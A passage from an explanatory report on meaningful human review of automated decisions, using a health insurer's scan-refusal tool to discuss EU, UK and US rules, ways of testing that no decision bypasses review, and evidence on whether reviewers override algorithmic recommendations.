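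The Dutch authority had given more detail in July 2025, in guidance for organisations that use algorithms to decide about people. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* explains that assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. In the consultation draft, which PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* describes, the authority also required that assessors have the power to override the algorithm, and warned that time pressure or an unclear interface could affect the outcome. At the insurer, a reviewer who checked only the fields the tool had read would not meet this standard if those fields did not include page four.

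### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom relaxed its restriction on automated decisions on 5 February 2026. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally make significant decisions by machine alone if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits where they use health data and other sensitive information. The test for human review is now in legislation, as Article 22A of the UK GDPR defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement".

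The legislation leaves the regulator to explain what that means. In draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office expects the person involved to:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
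- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The person should apply these criteria to every decision, before the organisation acts on it. Designing the system, typing in the data, or reviewing a case only after the patient complains doesn't count. The organisation should also record how the person was involved. Under these criteria, the nightly job that releases cases after 48 hours would make automated decisions, even if reviewers had examined every other case that day.

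The ICO also rejects occasional spot checks, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. In the earlier example, the insurer made fewer total errors by sending only the 200 riskiest of its 1,000 daily cases to reviewers. Under the draft guidance, the other 800 would be solely automated decisions based on health data. The insurer would need either each patient's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. Selective review could therefore be harder to justify legally than reviewing every case, even when it produces fewer errors.

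The guidance still appears to be a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final text was due that summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, which is not expected to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account. The ICO (2026) also announced that it would become the Information Commission on 30 September.

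The ICO's study of recruitment shows how a review can meet the criteria for some candidates but not others. The regulator spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose who went through to the next stage. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that managers often concentrated on high-scoring candidates and were unlikely to review the scores or answers of the rest.

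In the regulator's case study, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but she reads the green applications first and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats those rejections as solely automated, even though she made them herself. An employer who looked at her average time per application might miss this, because the time she spends on green applications raises the average. For the same reason, the insurer should examine its reviewers' work on proposed refusals separately from their work on proposed approvals.

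The study covers too few employers to show how common the problem is, and it did not measure how many good candidates the managers missed. But it casts doubt on what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey of organisations using AI in which 84% said they checked automated outputs and only 2% reported no oversight at all. It also cites a finding that 1% of British businesses handling digitised personal data used automated decision-making in 2024, and takes this low figure to mean that many systems keep a person involved. The recruitment study suggests that some of those businesses had misclassified their systems.

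### State rules in the United States

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decision-making technology, and the duties they impose apply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A lender could use its software permissions to show that a loan officer has this authority. Showing that she analysed the output would be harder, because a record that she opened the file doesn't show how she assessed it.

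Arizona's House Bill 2175, effective from July 2026, covers the kind of decision in the running example. Before a health insurer refuses a claim or a request for prior authorisation on medical grounds, a medical director must review the refusal individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on another source's recommendation, which would include an AI tool's. The law applies to refusals, so the insurer could still approve requests automatically.

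Whether a reviewer can meet the requirement of independent judgement depends heavily on the number of cases. Suppose the tool proposes 200 refusals a day and one medical director handles them all. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the director would have 2.4 minutes for each. The insurer could produce a signed decision for every refusal, but a patient could fairly ask how the director had reached an independent view of a long file in that time. A record of the director's own opinion, entered before the tool's recommendation appeared, would be more convincing evidence of independent judgement than a signature.

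None of these rules prescribes an experiment with reviewers, so an organisation has to work out from their wording what evidence to keep.

| Rule | Powers the reviewer must have | Evidence that would show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Understand and interpret the output, override or reverse it, and stop the system | Working controls, training and staffing records, and test results showing that oversight reduces harm |
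| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two competent people with authority must each confirm a biometric match | Two separately made decisions, both recorded before any action |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Authority to change the outcome after a real assessment | Records of what the reviewer examined, and a comparison of decisions made with and without the recommendation |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A, with the draft guidance | Discretion and authority to alter every decision before it takes effect | A record of involvement in each case, analysed separately for favourable and unfavourable recommendations |
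| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and make or change the decision | Software permissions, training records and case notes that refer to information beyond the output |
| Arizona House Bill 2175 | A medical director must use independent medical judgement on each refusal | A signed decision for each refusal, with medical reasons and enough time to have read the file |

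## Can tests show that no decision skips review?

To meet the British draft guidance on human involvement, the insurer has to show that no refusal letter goes out unreviewed. Tests can show that the routes around review that testers know about are closed, but they can't rule out others. So the insurer also needs software with few routes to check, and it needs to compare each day's letters with the reviews on file.

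### The property to test

"A person reviews every case" is too vague to test. A more exact version is that before the software executes an action, an authorised reviewer has made a valid decision on the same case, the same recommendation and the same action. For every executed action *e*, there must be a recorded decision *d* that meets six conditions:

- time(*d*) < time(*e*). The reviewer decided before the action, so nobody can sign off yesterday's letters this morning.
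- case(*d*) = case(*e*). She decided on this patient's file, in the version that is current when the letter goes out.
- recommendation(*d*) = recommendation(*e*). The tool has not issued a new recommendation since she decided.
- action(*d*) = action(*e*). The letter carries out what she chose. If she approved the scan, a refusal letter breaks the rule even though she reviewed the case.
- authorised(reviewer(*d*)). She had the authority to decide this kind of case.
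- No other action has used *d*, so one confirmation cannot trigger two payments.

Testers can turn this into a state machine, which is a list of the states a case can be in and the moves the software allows between them. At the insurer, a case goes through five states:

Received → Recommended → In review → Decided → Executed

When the physician sends new notes, a case goes back to Received from any of the three middle states, because the tool has to read the file again. A case never leaves Executed, since an appeal opens a new case. There are 20 possible moves between the five states. The insurer allows seven of them, and testers should attempt the other 13. The only allowed move into Executed is from Decided, and the software may make it only if all six conditions hold.

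OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, treats skipped steps as a known type of flaw. Its 2025 list of ten kinds of business logic abuse includes skipped states and transitions that the software fails to validate, according to *Refunded but Rewarded* (2026), a paper on abuse of cashback schemes. These flaws are hard to notice because each request looks normal and only the order is wrong.

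### Where the check belongs

Suppose the insurer's programmers disable the confirm button until the reviewer opens the file. This stops only people who use the screen. The button sends a message to the insurer's server, and another program with access to the server can send the same message. OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, written for banks and their developers, therefore recommends enforcing approval on the server, with a final check tied to executing the transaction. At the insurer, the letter program would look up the reviewer's decision itself instead of relying on the program that requested the letter.

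This check applies complete mediation, which computer scientists had described by 1975, to every request for a letter, whoever makes it. MITRE's *CWE-841*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a file server that lacks it. The server checks that users have logged in before it sends them a file, but it shows the list of files to anyone who asks because the programmer forgot to add the check to that command. If ten routes led to the insurer's letter program and each had its own check, programmers could make the same mistake on any of them. A single check at the end covers all ten routes and any added later.

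Complete mediation also makes stored review results suspect. A database field set to "reviewed: yes" records an earlier check, and since then the reviewer may have lost her authority or the physician may have sent more notes. The gate should compare the decision with the case each time, even if this takes slightly longer.

A gate in front of the letter program cannot ensure review if another program can send letters without going through it. Google's engineers could similarly have run software without the required review by a colleague. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes how the company addressed this. Borg, the system that runs Google's programs, checks that a program meets its review policy before starting it and issuing the credentials it needs to reach other services. The check applies even if the employee or service making the request is otherwise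 authorised. The insurer could likewise give the credentials for the letter and payment programs only to the gate. A forgotten nightly job could then request a letter but not send one. Google is describing its own controls, so its account shows how such a design works but not how often people get round it.

### Ten paths to try

Testers need a list of every way an action could take effect. The list below covers the usual ones. Each test uses a case with no valid decision.

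| Path | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's screen | Goes straight to the address of the final confirmation page | The server refuses and no letter goes out |
| Programming interface, through which other programs send requests | Requests a letter with the status field set to "approved" | The server ignores that status and refuses |
| Batch import | Loads a file of cases from an older system, all labelled "approved" | Every case joins the review queue |
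| Retry | Makes the first attempt to send a reviewed letter fail, then adds notes before the program tries again | The second attempt fails because the decision has lapsed |
| Timeout default | Leaves a case unreviewed and moves the test clock forward 49 hours | A supervisor gets an alert and the case stays in the queue |
| Outage fallback | Shuts down the review service and requests a letter | The request waits until the service returns |
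| Configuration flag | Switches off each setting that affects review | The gate still blocks the case, or the software refuses to start |
| Administrator role | Tries to release the case as an administrator who is not a reviewer | The gate refuses and records the attempt |
| Service account, a login that programs use | Calls the letter program with the nightly job's login | The letter program refuses |
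| Direct database write | Changes "reviewed" from "no" to "yes" in the database | The gate finds no genuine decision and refuses |

Batch imports are suspect because they are what OWASP's *Testing for business logic* calls "handoff points", where software accepts data on the assumption that an earlier program has checked them. The timeout and outage tests show whether software fails open, meaning that it lets an action through when a check cannot run. Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, a vendor's guide, reports that the release candidate of OWASP's list of major web risks added a category that includes failing open.

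The database test may be impossible to pass completely. A database administrator who can change one field can often create a whole decision record. The gate can require each decision to have a digital signature made with a key that the administrator doesn't hold, but whoever manages that key could still forge a signature. If the insurer can't prevent forged decisions, it should at least be able to detect them.

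In every test, the testers should look for the letter rather than rely on the server's reply, because a server can return an error and still leave the letter in the outgoing queue. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) presents a benchmark of 132 business logic flaws and, for a similar reason, judges success by the effect on the application. These flaws consist of otherwise legitimate operations, so a test that watches for crashes or error codes can miss them.

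A path that isn't on the list is a harder problem. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, studied 25 open-source web applications, which had a median of 220 routes (addresses at which they accept requests) and as many as 999. The researchers collected 30 known access-control flaws in these applications and tried to find them automatically from the source code. Two code scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none. They can detect whether a standard check is present, but not whether it is the check the application needs. A language model asked to look for flaws found three, and the same model found 19 when the researchers made it map every route first and then examine them one by one.

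This is a good reason for the insurer to compile its list of paths from the code rather than from its engineers' memories. But the systematic search missed 11 of the 30 flaws, and a second model confirmed only 51% of its reports. The benchmark's flaws let users reach data or functions they aren't entitled to, so the rates could be different for flaws that let decisions skip review.

### Requests in the wrong order

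Y-Security's *Testing for the Circumvention of Work Flows* reproduces the procedure for testing workflows from OWASP's testing guide. The tester first completes the process normally and records the request the browser sends at each step. She then sends a later request without the earlier ones, changes the order, replays old requests, alters any field that records the user's current step, and sends requests that depend on one another at the same time. At the insurer, she might request the letter before any review, or resend yesterday's confirmation with another patient's case number.

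OWASP also publishes the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a list of requirements for developers and testers. Cornucopia's *Business Logic Security* reproduces a requirement from version 4 that the application process the steps "for the same user" in order and without skipping any. This wording doesn't quite fit the insurer, where the tool recommends, a reviewer decides and another program sends the letter. Each could complete its own steps in order while a case still skipped a step, so the insurer should apply the requirement to each case. Another requirement is that steps take a realistic human time, which would catch a script that confirms 200 cases in a minute but not a reviewer who waits without reading.

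A computer can test whether a letter can skip review once the insurer has written its review requirement as a property. OWASP's older guide describes the testing of business logic as a manual art that nobody can automate, which is true of general-purpose scanners because they don't contain the insurer's rule. *Anota* (2025), a paper on detecting business logic flaws, explains why tools that feed random inputs to a program are better at finding memory errors. A memory error is always wrong, but an unreviewed letter is wrong only under the insurer's rule.

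The test program generates random sequences of events, such as "new notes arrive", "the reviewer confirms", "the letter program fails" and "the program retries". It runs each sequence on a test copy of the system and, after every event, compares the letters sent with those the state machine allows. With ten kinds of event, there are one million possible sequences of six events, far more than anyone would write by hand. When a sequence produces an unreviewed letter, the test program removes events one at a time to find the shortest version that still fails, which makes the fault easier to understand.

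Generated tests can't replace hand-written ones. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) cites a comparison of the two by Ravi and Coblenz across 40 Python projects. Together, the tests detected 1,610 planted faults. Hand-written tests found 1,365 and generated tests found 467, and both kinds found only about 15% of the faults. Each generated test was about 50 times as effective as a hand-written one, but the projects had far fewer of them. Of the faults that generated tests found, 96% appeared within 350 inputs, so running the same test all night would probably add little, though a workflow with rare combinations of events might need more inputs.

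Canedo's own study examines a mistake that makes a test useless: taking the expected answer from the program under test. One test of an air traffic simulator checked that aircraft circled in a pattern of the right width, to within 6%. A planted fault reduced the speed from 230 to 200 knots and made the pattern 24% too narrow. The test still passed because it used the same wrong speed to calculate the expected width. When Canedo took the speed from published procedures instead, the tests caught eight more of the 46 planted faults. The study has one author and covers one system, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is. At the insurer, a tester would make it by relying on the gate to determine whether a letter was permitted. The test should instead read the outgoing letters and the reviewers' decisions directly.

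### Roles and simultaneous events

Role tests repeat the same attempts under different logins. If the insurer has five kinds of user, such as clerks, reviewers, supervisors, administrators and service accounts, 20 attempts make 100 combinations, which a computer can run after every software change. Testers should also include users who narrowly lack the authority to review a case, such as a reviewer qualified for dental claims but not for scans, or one whose authority ended yesterday. Version 4.0 of the ASVS, which G5 Cybersecurity reposts, mentions segregation of duties for high-value applications. At the insurer, this could mean that the clerk who entered a request cannot also review it.

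Duarte and colleagues illustrate a related mistake with an invoicing application. It checks that the user has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to her account, so any customer can read any invoice. The insurer's gate would have the same flaw if it checked that a reviewer had made a decision, but not that the decision was about this case. A test with only one case in the database would never reveal this flaw, so each test needs at least two cases.

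Other faults appear only when two things happen at nearly the same time. Suppose the gate finds a valid decision, but the physician's new notes arrive a tenth of a second later and invalidate it before the letter program sends the letter. *What's New in ASVS v5* (Yardeni, 2026) demonstrates this kind of fault in a program that should allow five attempts at a login code. When 50 attempts arrived together, the program let 47 through because it read the counter for many of them before it had updated the counter for the others.

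The demonstration also shows that a test can pass while a fault remains. Yardeni first replaced the counter's storage with a type designed for simultaneous use. The test then passed and the automatic detector for simultaneous-access faults reported nothing, but the program still checked the limit and updated the counter in separate steps. The fault remained until a lock made the check and the update a single operation, as version 5.0 of the ASVS requires.

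The insurer can test for the fault by pausing the gate between the check and the release, adding a page to the file, and letting the gate continue. This is more reliable than sending thousands of requests and hoping that two collide. The fault is harder to fix if an outside company prints the letters, because the insurer can't lock that company's system. The insurer could have the printer ask for confirmation immediately before printing, which shortens the time between the check and printing but doesn't eliminate it.

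### Tying the approval to the content

A reviewer approves a particular refusal based on a particular file. OWASP recommends that a change to a transaction's data cancel any earlier approval, and that each approval work only once and for a limited time. Its cheat sheet also recommends showing people the significant details of what they are approving, a principle it calls "What You See Is What You Sign".

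The insurer could do this with a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents and that almost certainly changes if the contents do. When the reviewer decides, the software calculates a fingerprint of the case, the recommendation and her chosen action, and stores it with her decision. At execution, the gate recalculates the fingerprint and blocks the action if the two differ. Google Cloud sells a comparable control for software releases, in which each required check adds a digital signature that the system verifies before deploying the software.

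The insurer must decide what the fingerprint covers. If it includes the patient's telephone number, correcting one digit will send the case back for another review. If it leaves out attachments, the refusal will stand even if the physician adds page four. Testers should change one field at a time and confirm that the approval lapses when the field matters to the decision and otherwise stays valid. They should also compare the stored file with the reviewer's screen, because a fingerprint of the full file is no evidence that the screen displayed all of it.

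The following test combines the list of paths with a lapsed approval. In this version of the running example, the physician reports the weak leg only after the reviewer has confirmed the refusal.

```
for each path in all_paths:
    case = new_request("MRI scan, lower back")
    recommend(case, "refuse")
    decide(reviewer, case, "refuse")
    add_notes(case, "new weakness in left leg")

    try_to_execute(path, case, "refuse")
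    advance_clock(49 hours)
    run_all_waiting_jobs()
    check letters_sent(case) = []
    check payment_instructions(case) = []

    recommend(case, "approve")
    decide(reviewer, case, "approve")
    try_to_execute(normal_path, case, "approve")
    run_all_waiting_jobs()
    check letters_sent(case) = ["approve"]
```

Each path gets a new case, so an earlier attempt can't affect a later one. The test moves the clock forward 49 hours because a job that releases cases after 48 hours would otherwise send the letter after the test had ended. The second half checks that a properly reviewed approval produces exactly one letter. Without this check, a system that never sent letters would pass.

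### Removing the check on purpose

A test suite that always passes may be unable to detect faults. The insurer's engineers can check this by damaging the gate in a test copy and seeing whether the suite fails, a method called mutation testing. Removing one condition at a time is more informative than removing the whole gate. If the engineers delete the comparison of case versions, the test above should fail. If they delete the check on the reviewer's authority, a role test should fail. The property has six conditions, so the engineers need at least six damaged versions. If any version passes, the suite is missing a test.

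*Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) counts a planted fault as caught only if, in the same test, the original program satisfies the stated property and the damaged one violates it. At the insurer, the damaged program would have to send out an unreviewed letter. A test that fails because the damaged program crashed doesn't count, since it doesn't show that the suite would detect a bypass.

Many organisations instead measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing methods of generating tests, uses planted faults because higher coverage doesn't always mean that tests find more bugs. For example, a test that sends one properly reviewed case through the insurer's gate could run nearly every line of the gate's code, yet would still pass if the gate accepted every case.

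### Daily reconciliation

All these tests take place before anything goes wrong, while reconciliation checks what the system has done. Each day, a program searches the review records for a valid earlier decision matching each letter and payment instruction that went out. If the printing company reports 1,003 letters on Tuesday and the program finds matching decisions for 1,000, the other three bypassed review, even if the system passed every test. Staff can contact those patients, review their cases and trace how the letters got out.

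Checking each decision against its letter can also reveal problems. A decision with no letter may be an override that got stuck, and a refusal letter for a decision to approve suggests that another program changed the outcome afterwards.

The list of letters has to come from the printing company or the payment system. If the insurer used the gate's own log, a letter that never went through the gate would be missing from both lists, and the comparison would not detect it. The program should also check the six conditions with its own code, for the reason Canedo gives.

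Google checks running software in a similar way at least once a day and alerts the owners of any program that doesn't comply with current policy. Unlike Google, which can stop a program that fails, the insurer can't recall a letter once the patient has read it. It could reduce the harm by running the comparison each evening before the printer posts the day's refusals.

A month without an unmatched letter is encouraging but limited evidence that no decision skips review. At 1,000 cases a day, the month covers 30,000 cases. If bypasses affected cases independently, finding none would put the rate below about 0.01%, or one case every ten days, with 95% confidence. But bypasses tend to come in groups. An outage could release 400 unreviewed letters in an afternoon after months without a bypass, so the comparison is much stronger evidence if the period includes an outage and a major software update.

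### Emergency routes

A gate that never opens without a review can also do harm. If the review service fails on a Friday evening, a patient who needs an urgent scan may have to wait until Monday. Google lets developers deploy unreviewed software in an emergency, partly in case the checking system itself breaks down. The developer sets a special flag and gives a justification, which the system records with a snapshot of the code. The system also notifies the central security team and the team responsible for the service. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes a similar "breakglass" option for customers, which records the deployment in the audit log so that staff can examine it afterwards.

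If the insurer lets a recommendation take effect on Friday and has someone review it on Monday, the decision still bypassed review. The insurer should count it as a bypass and report it separately, even after someone signs it on Monday, rather than record the case as reviewed.

The insurer can avoid most of this problem by letting staff bypass the tool but keep the reviewer. An on-call physician could read the request, decide by telephone and enter the decision when the service returns, so the tool's recommendation would never take effect by itself. If no physician is available, the bypass should allow only approvals. An unnecessary scan costs money, but a wrong refusal could leave a patient with lasting damage, and an emergency is unlikely to require a refusal within the hour.

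An emergency route needs its own tests, which should confirm that only named staff can open it, that they must give a reason, that it closes after a set time, that it cannot be used to release refusals, and that every case it releases appears in the next day's reconciliation and review queue. The insurer should also monitor how often staff use the route. Two cases a month could be genuine emergencies, but 200 a week would mean staff are using it to clear the backlog.

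### What passing tests leave open

Even a large set of passing tests covers only the listed paths and the sequences the computer happened to generate. The test copy may also differ from the live system, for example because an engineer once gave an old account extra permissions that nobody copied across. Tests of the gate also cannot show whether a reviewer who confirmed a refusal had read the file.

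Formal model checking can close one of these gaps. An engineer writes a precise description of the workflow, and a program checks every situation the description allows. Suppose the description records which of the five states a case is in and three yes-or-no facts: whether the decision matches the current file, whether the reviewer has authority, and whether a retry is waiting. This gives at most 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 combinations for one case and 1,600 for two, which a computer can check almost instantly. The program either confirms that no case reaches Executed without a valid decision or produces a sequence of events that gets one there. Random tests might miss such a sequence, especially if it involves a retry, a timeout and new notes in an unusual order.

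However, the proof applies only to the description, not to the software. If the engineer left the nightly job out of the description, the program will confirm the property even though the real system violates it every night. The property can also hold trivially, for example if a mistake in the description prevents any case from reaching Executed. Vacuity checks can detect this, but Canedo points out that they don't catch a rule that compares two values from the same faulty component.

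Some researchers have tried to verify the applications themselves. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026), a paper on detecting broken access control, cites Rubicon, a 2012 project on bounded verification of web applications. Bounded verification checks every possibility up to a chosen size. For example, if it checks all sequences of up to six events, it can't rule out a bypass that takes seven.

For a particular system, the answer depends on how many components can cause an action. If the insurer can show that only the gate holds working credentials for the letter and payment programs, testers have one small component to examine thoroughly. They can check its design with a model, test each of its six conditions, and confirm that the test suite fails when any condition is missing. Several months of reconciliation against the printer's and the payment system's own records, including an outage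 and a software update, would then be strong evidence that no decision skips review. Someone would still control the gate's settings and keys, so changes to those should need a second person's approval, as changes to Google's review policies do. But if an old payment system accepts instructions from 30 programs, the insurer can claim only that it hasn't found a bypass.

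## Can reviewers overturn a recommendation in practice?

Suppose the review gate works, and the insurer's reviewer finds the note on page four and disagrees with the tool. The patient gets the scan only if the reviewer finishes entering her decision and it reaches the hospital. Testers can use scripted cases to follow the decision through the software, as they did for bypasses. To find out whether overriding is so laborious that reviewers give up, testers need to time the process and examine how the insurer pays and supervises its reviewers.

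### What each choice has to do

The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes an imaginary university system that sorts student enquiries and allows staff to approve, edit or refer. A workflow diagram would show this as a human decision, even though staff may also need to reject a recommendation, pause the process, ask for more information, or reverse an action already taken. A reviewer at the insurer needs at least six choices.

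| Choice | Example | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | She confirms a refusal | One refusal letter goes out, with the reason and the way to appeal |
| Change | The tool proposes six physiotherapy sessions and she grants ten | The letter, the clinic's authorisation and the payment limit all show ten |
| Reject | She approves the scan that the tool proposed to refuse | An approval letter goes out and the hospital can book the scan |
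| Ask for more information | She asks the physician how weak the leg is | The physician gets her question, the case waits, and the tool reads the file again when the answer arrives |
| Escalate | She sends the case to a spine specialist | The specialist sees the file and her opinion, and a supervisor gets an alert if he doesn't reply |
| Stop the system | She notices that the tool has ignored the last pages of several files | The tool makes no more recommendations, unsent refusals stay on hold, and physicians decide urgent requests without it |

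A reviewer overrides a recommendation only by changing or rejecting it. Asking a question or escalating the case postpones the decision, and the recommendation could take effect in the meantime. Testers should therefore repeat the 49-hour timeout test on an escalated case.

### Following an override to the letter

In the basic test, a tester takes a case with a proposed refusal, enters an approval and runs every waiting job. The test passes if the patient gets exactly one letter, the letter approves the scan, and the hospital and the payment system receive matching instructions. Somebody should also read the letter, because if the template takes its explanation from the recommendation, the letter could approve the scan and then tell the patient to try physiotherapy first.

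The override also has to last. Testers should run the nightly batch, import last week's file again, and install a new version of the model, checking after each step that the approval still stands. Because a new recommendation cancels any earlier decision, a tool that rereads every open case each night will keep returning the overridden case to the reviewer's queue until she gives in. The insurer can prevent this by letting the tool reread a decided case only when its file has changed.

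Partial changes are easier to lose than complete ones. Suppose a reviewer raises the number of sessions from six to ten, and a clerk who opened the case earlier then saves a corrected telephone number. If the clerk's program writes back its old copy of the whole record, the number of sessions goes back to six. Testers should change each field alone and then in pairs. Eight editable fields require 8 single tests and 28 paired tests, which a computer can run in minutes.

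Reversing a decision after the letter has gone out means opening a new case. The software then has to send a correction, tell the hospital, reimburse the patient for anything they bought in the meantime, and correct copies of the old decision. If the tool treats earlier refusals as a reason for later ones, a mistaken refusal could count against the patient for years after the insurer has apologised for it.

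To test the stop function, testers put at least one case in each of the five states, press stop under an ordinary reviewer's login, and check what happens to each case. The system should issue no new recommendations and send no refusals, but reviewers should still be able to open files and approve treatment. Testers then restart the system. Each held case should go back to a reviewer, because a stop that held 300 refusals and released them all on restart would only delay the harm.

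All of this requires a copy of the system with invented cases, which some organisations lack. Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend, harm themselves or break the terms of their leave. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit carried out with the Catalan prison authorities, reports that no such test environment existed. The auditors could not use the tool themselves and relied on documents, interviews and a demonstration.

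### Comparing the effort

An override can pass every functional test and still be too much trouble for reviewers to use. The University of Kent piece points out that a system encourages approval if approving takes one click and rejecting takes several steps or a written justification.

To measure the difference, testers can tell reviewers which decision to enter, so that reading time doesn't affect the result. Suppose the insurer has ten reviewers who each handle 100 cases in an eight-hour day, or one every 4.8 minutes, and the test gives these averages.

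| | Confirm the refusal | Approve the scan instead |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1 | 14 |
| Compulsory fields | 0 | 6 |
| Time to enter the decision | 5 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Extra approval | None | A supervisor's signature |
| Counts towards the daily target | At once | After the supervisor signs |

With the hit rate and false alarm rate assumed earlier, the reviewers make 49 overrides a day, or about five each. The extra work takes each reviewer about 19 minutes a day, enough time for four more cases. A reviewer who could meet a target of 100 cases by confirming every recommendation would therefore finish only 96 after five overrides. If a bonus depends on reaching 100, reviewers have a financial reason to agree with the tool.

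The supervisor's time also limits how many overrides can go through. If each one takes her five minutes, 49 a day take about four hours. If she has only two hours, she signs 24, and the backlog grows by 25 patients a day. Testers should measure how long overrides wait for her signature under normal staffing, because a supervisor who knows about the test may sign within minutes.

Penalties for overriding are harder to detect than extra clicks. Suppose supervisors check every override but only 1% of confirmations. They will see all 19 of the day's mistaken overrides, but if reviewers confirm 20 wrong recommendations a day, supervisors will find only about one every five days. Reviewers would soon learn that a mistaken override is more likely to get them into trouble than a mistaken confirmation. The insurer should check the same percentage of overrides as of confirmations, and compare the appraisals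 of reviewers who override often with those of equally accurate colleagues who override less.

Testing the screen's defaults and buttons requires reviewers to make real choices. The insurer could give reviewers closed requests and randomly vary whether the screen preselects the tool's proposal, preselects nothing, or shows "approve" and "refuse" as buttons of equal size. If decisions differ between versions, the layout is influencing them. Testers should also check what happens when they press Enter without choosing anything, and time how long it takes to override the tool in each direction. If changing an approval to a refusal takes one click and the reverse takes 14, the design favours refusals whatever the tool recommends.

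The insurer can narrow the gap by making overrides quicker or confirmations slower. Adding 15 seconds to each of the day's 951 confirmations would take about four hours of reviewers' time. Shortening the form therefore seems the better start, though it may mean asking for less of a rationale. Whether written reasons improve decisions is a separate question.

### When the scores were wrong in Allegheny County

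In real work, requiring an extra approval doesn't always stop people from overriding a recommendation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to show a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the screen labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who wanted to drop it needed a supervisor's approval.

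The county later discovered that faulty database queries had been returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so workers had seen wrong scores. An experiment that did this deliberately would have been unethical. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made, using data on 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017.

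Workers investigated 66% of the calls labelled mandatory, so they overrode the label about a third of the time. They investigated 57% of the calls that had the label only because of the fault. The 66% includes those calls, so the gap in investigation rates between correctly and wrongly labelled calls must be wider than nine percentage points. Workers did take the tool into account, though. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the calls that deserved the label, up from 58% before.

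Call workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than too high. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. After investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that call workers had found families with real problems. Scores that were too high showed no comparably clear pattern except at the top of the scale.

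De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still see the correct information in the original records and had learned to make these decisions without a score. Staff who joined later might do worse. The tool also didn't explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the zeros, or it might have led workers to think they didn't need to check the records. The study didn't vary any of these factors, so it can't separate their effects.

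A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from what the same model would have produced with correct inputs. The study therefore doesn't show whether workers notice when a model has the right data but is still mistaken, as the insurer's tool may be about the scan. Many of the errors were small, and workers could have decided not to pursue a call for reasons unrelated to its score, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

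The study also doesn't show how many overrides the supervisor's approval prevented, because it had no similar calls without that rule to compare. The insurer could find out by requiring approval only for treatments above a set price, such as €1,000, and comparing override rates just below and just above it. Treatments priced at €990 and €1,010 are much alike, so a sharp drop in overrides above the limit would probably be due to the approval rule.

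### Disagreement rates in Spain and Poland

Public agencies in Europe report much less disagreement than Allegheny County, but their figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman's current or former partner will attack her again. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* reports that officials gave the same figure in 2024, although officers are trained to overrule the tool when the evidence calls for it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the 95% to a 2014 study, so the later reports may all be repeating that measurement.

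AlgorithmWatch says officers can raise the score by hand. If they cannot lower it, the remaining 5% includes only cases in which they rated the danger higher than the tool did.

Officers did have errors to correct. Spain's Interior Ministry found that 14% of women whom the tool rated at low risk reported further harm. A judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed found that the tool had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. The 95% acceptance rate was therefore not a sign of accurate scores, though officers may not have been able to identify the dangerous cases at the time.

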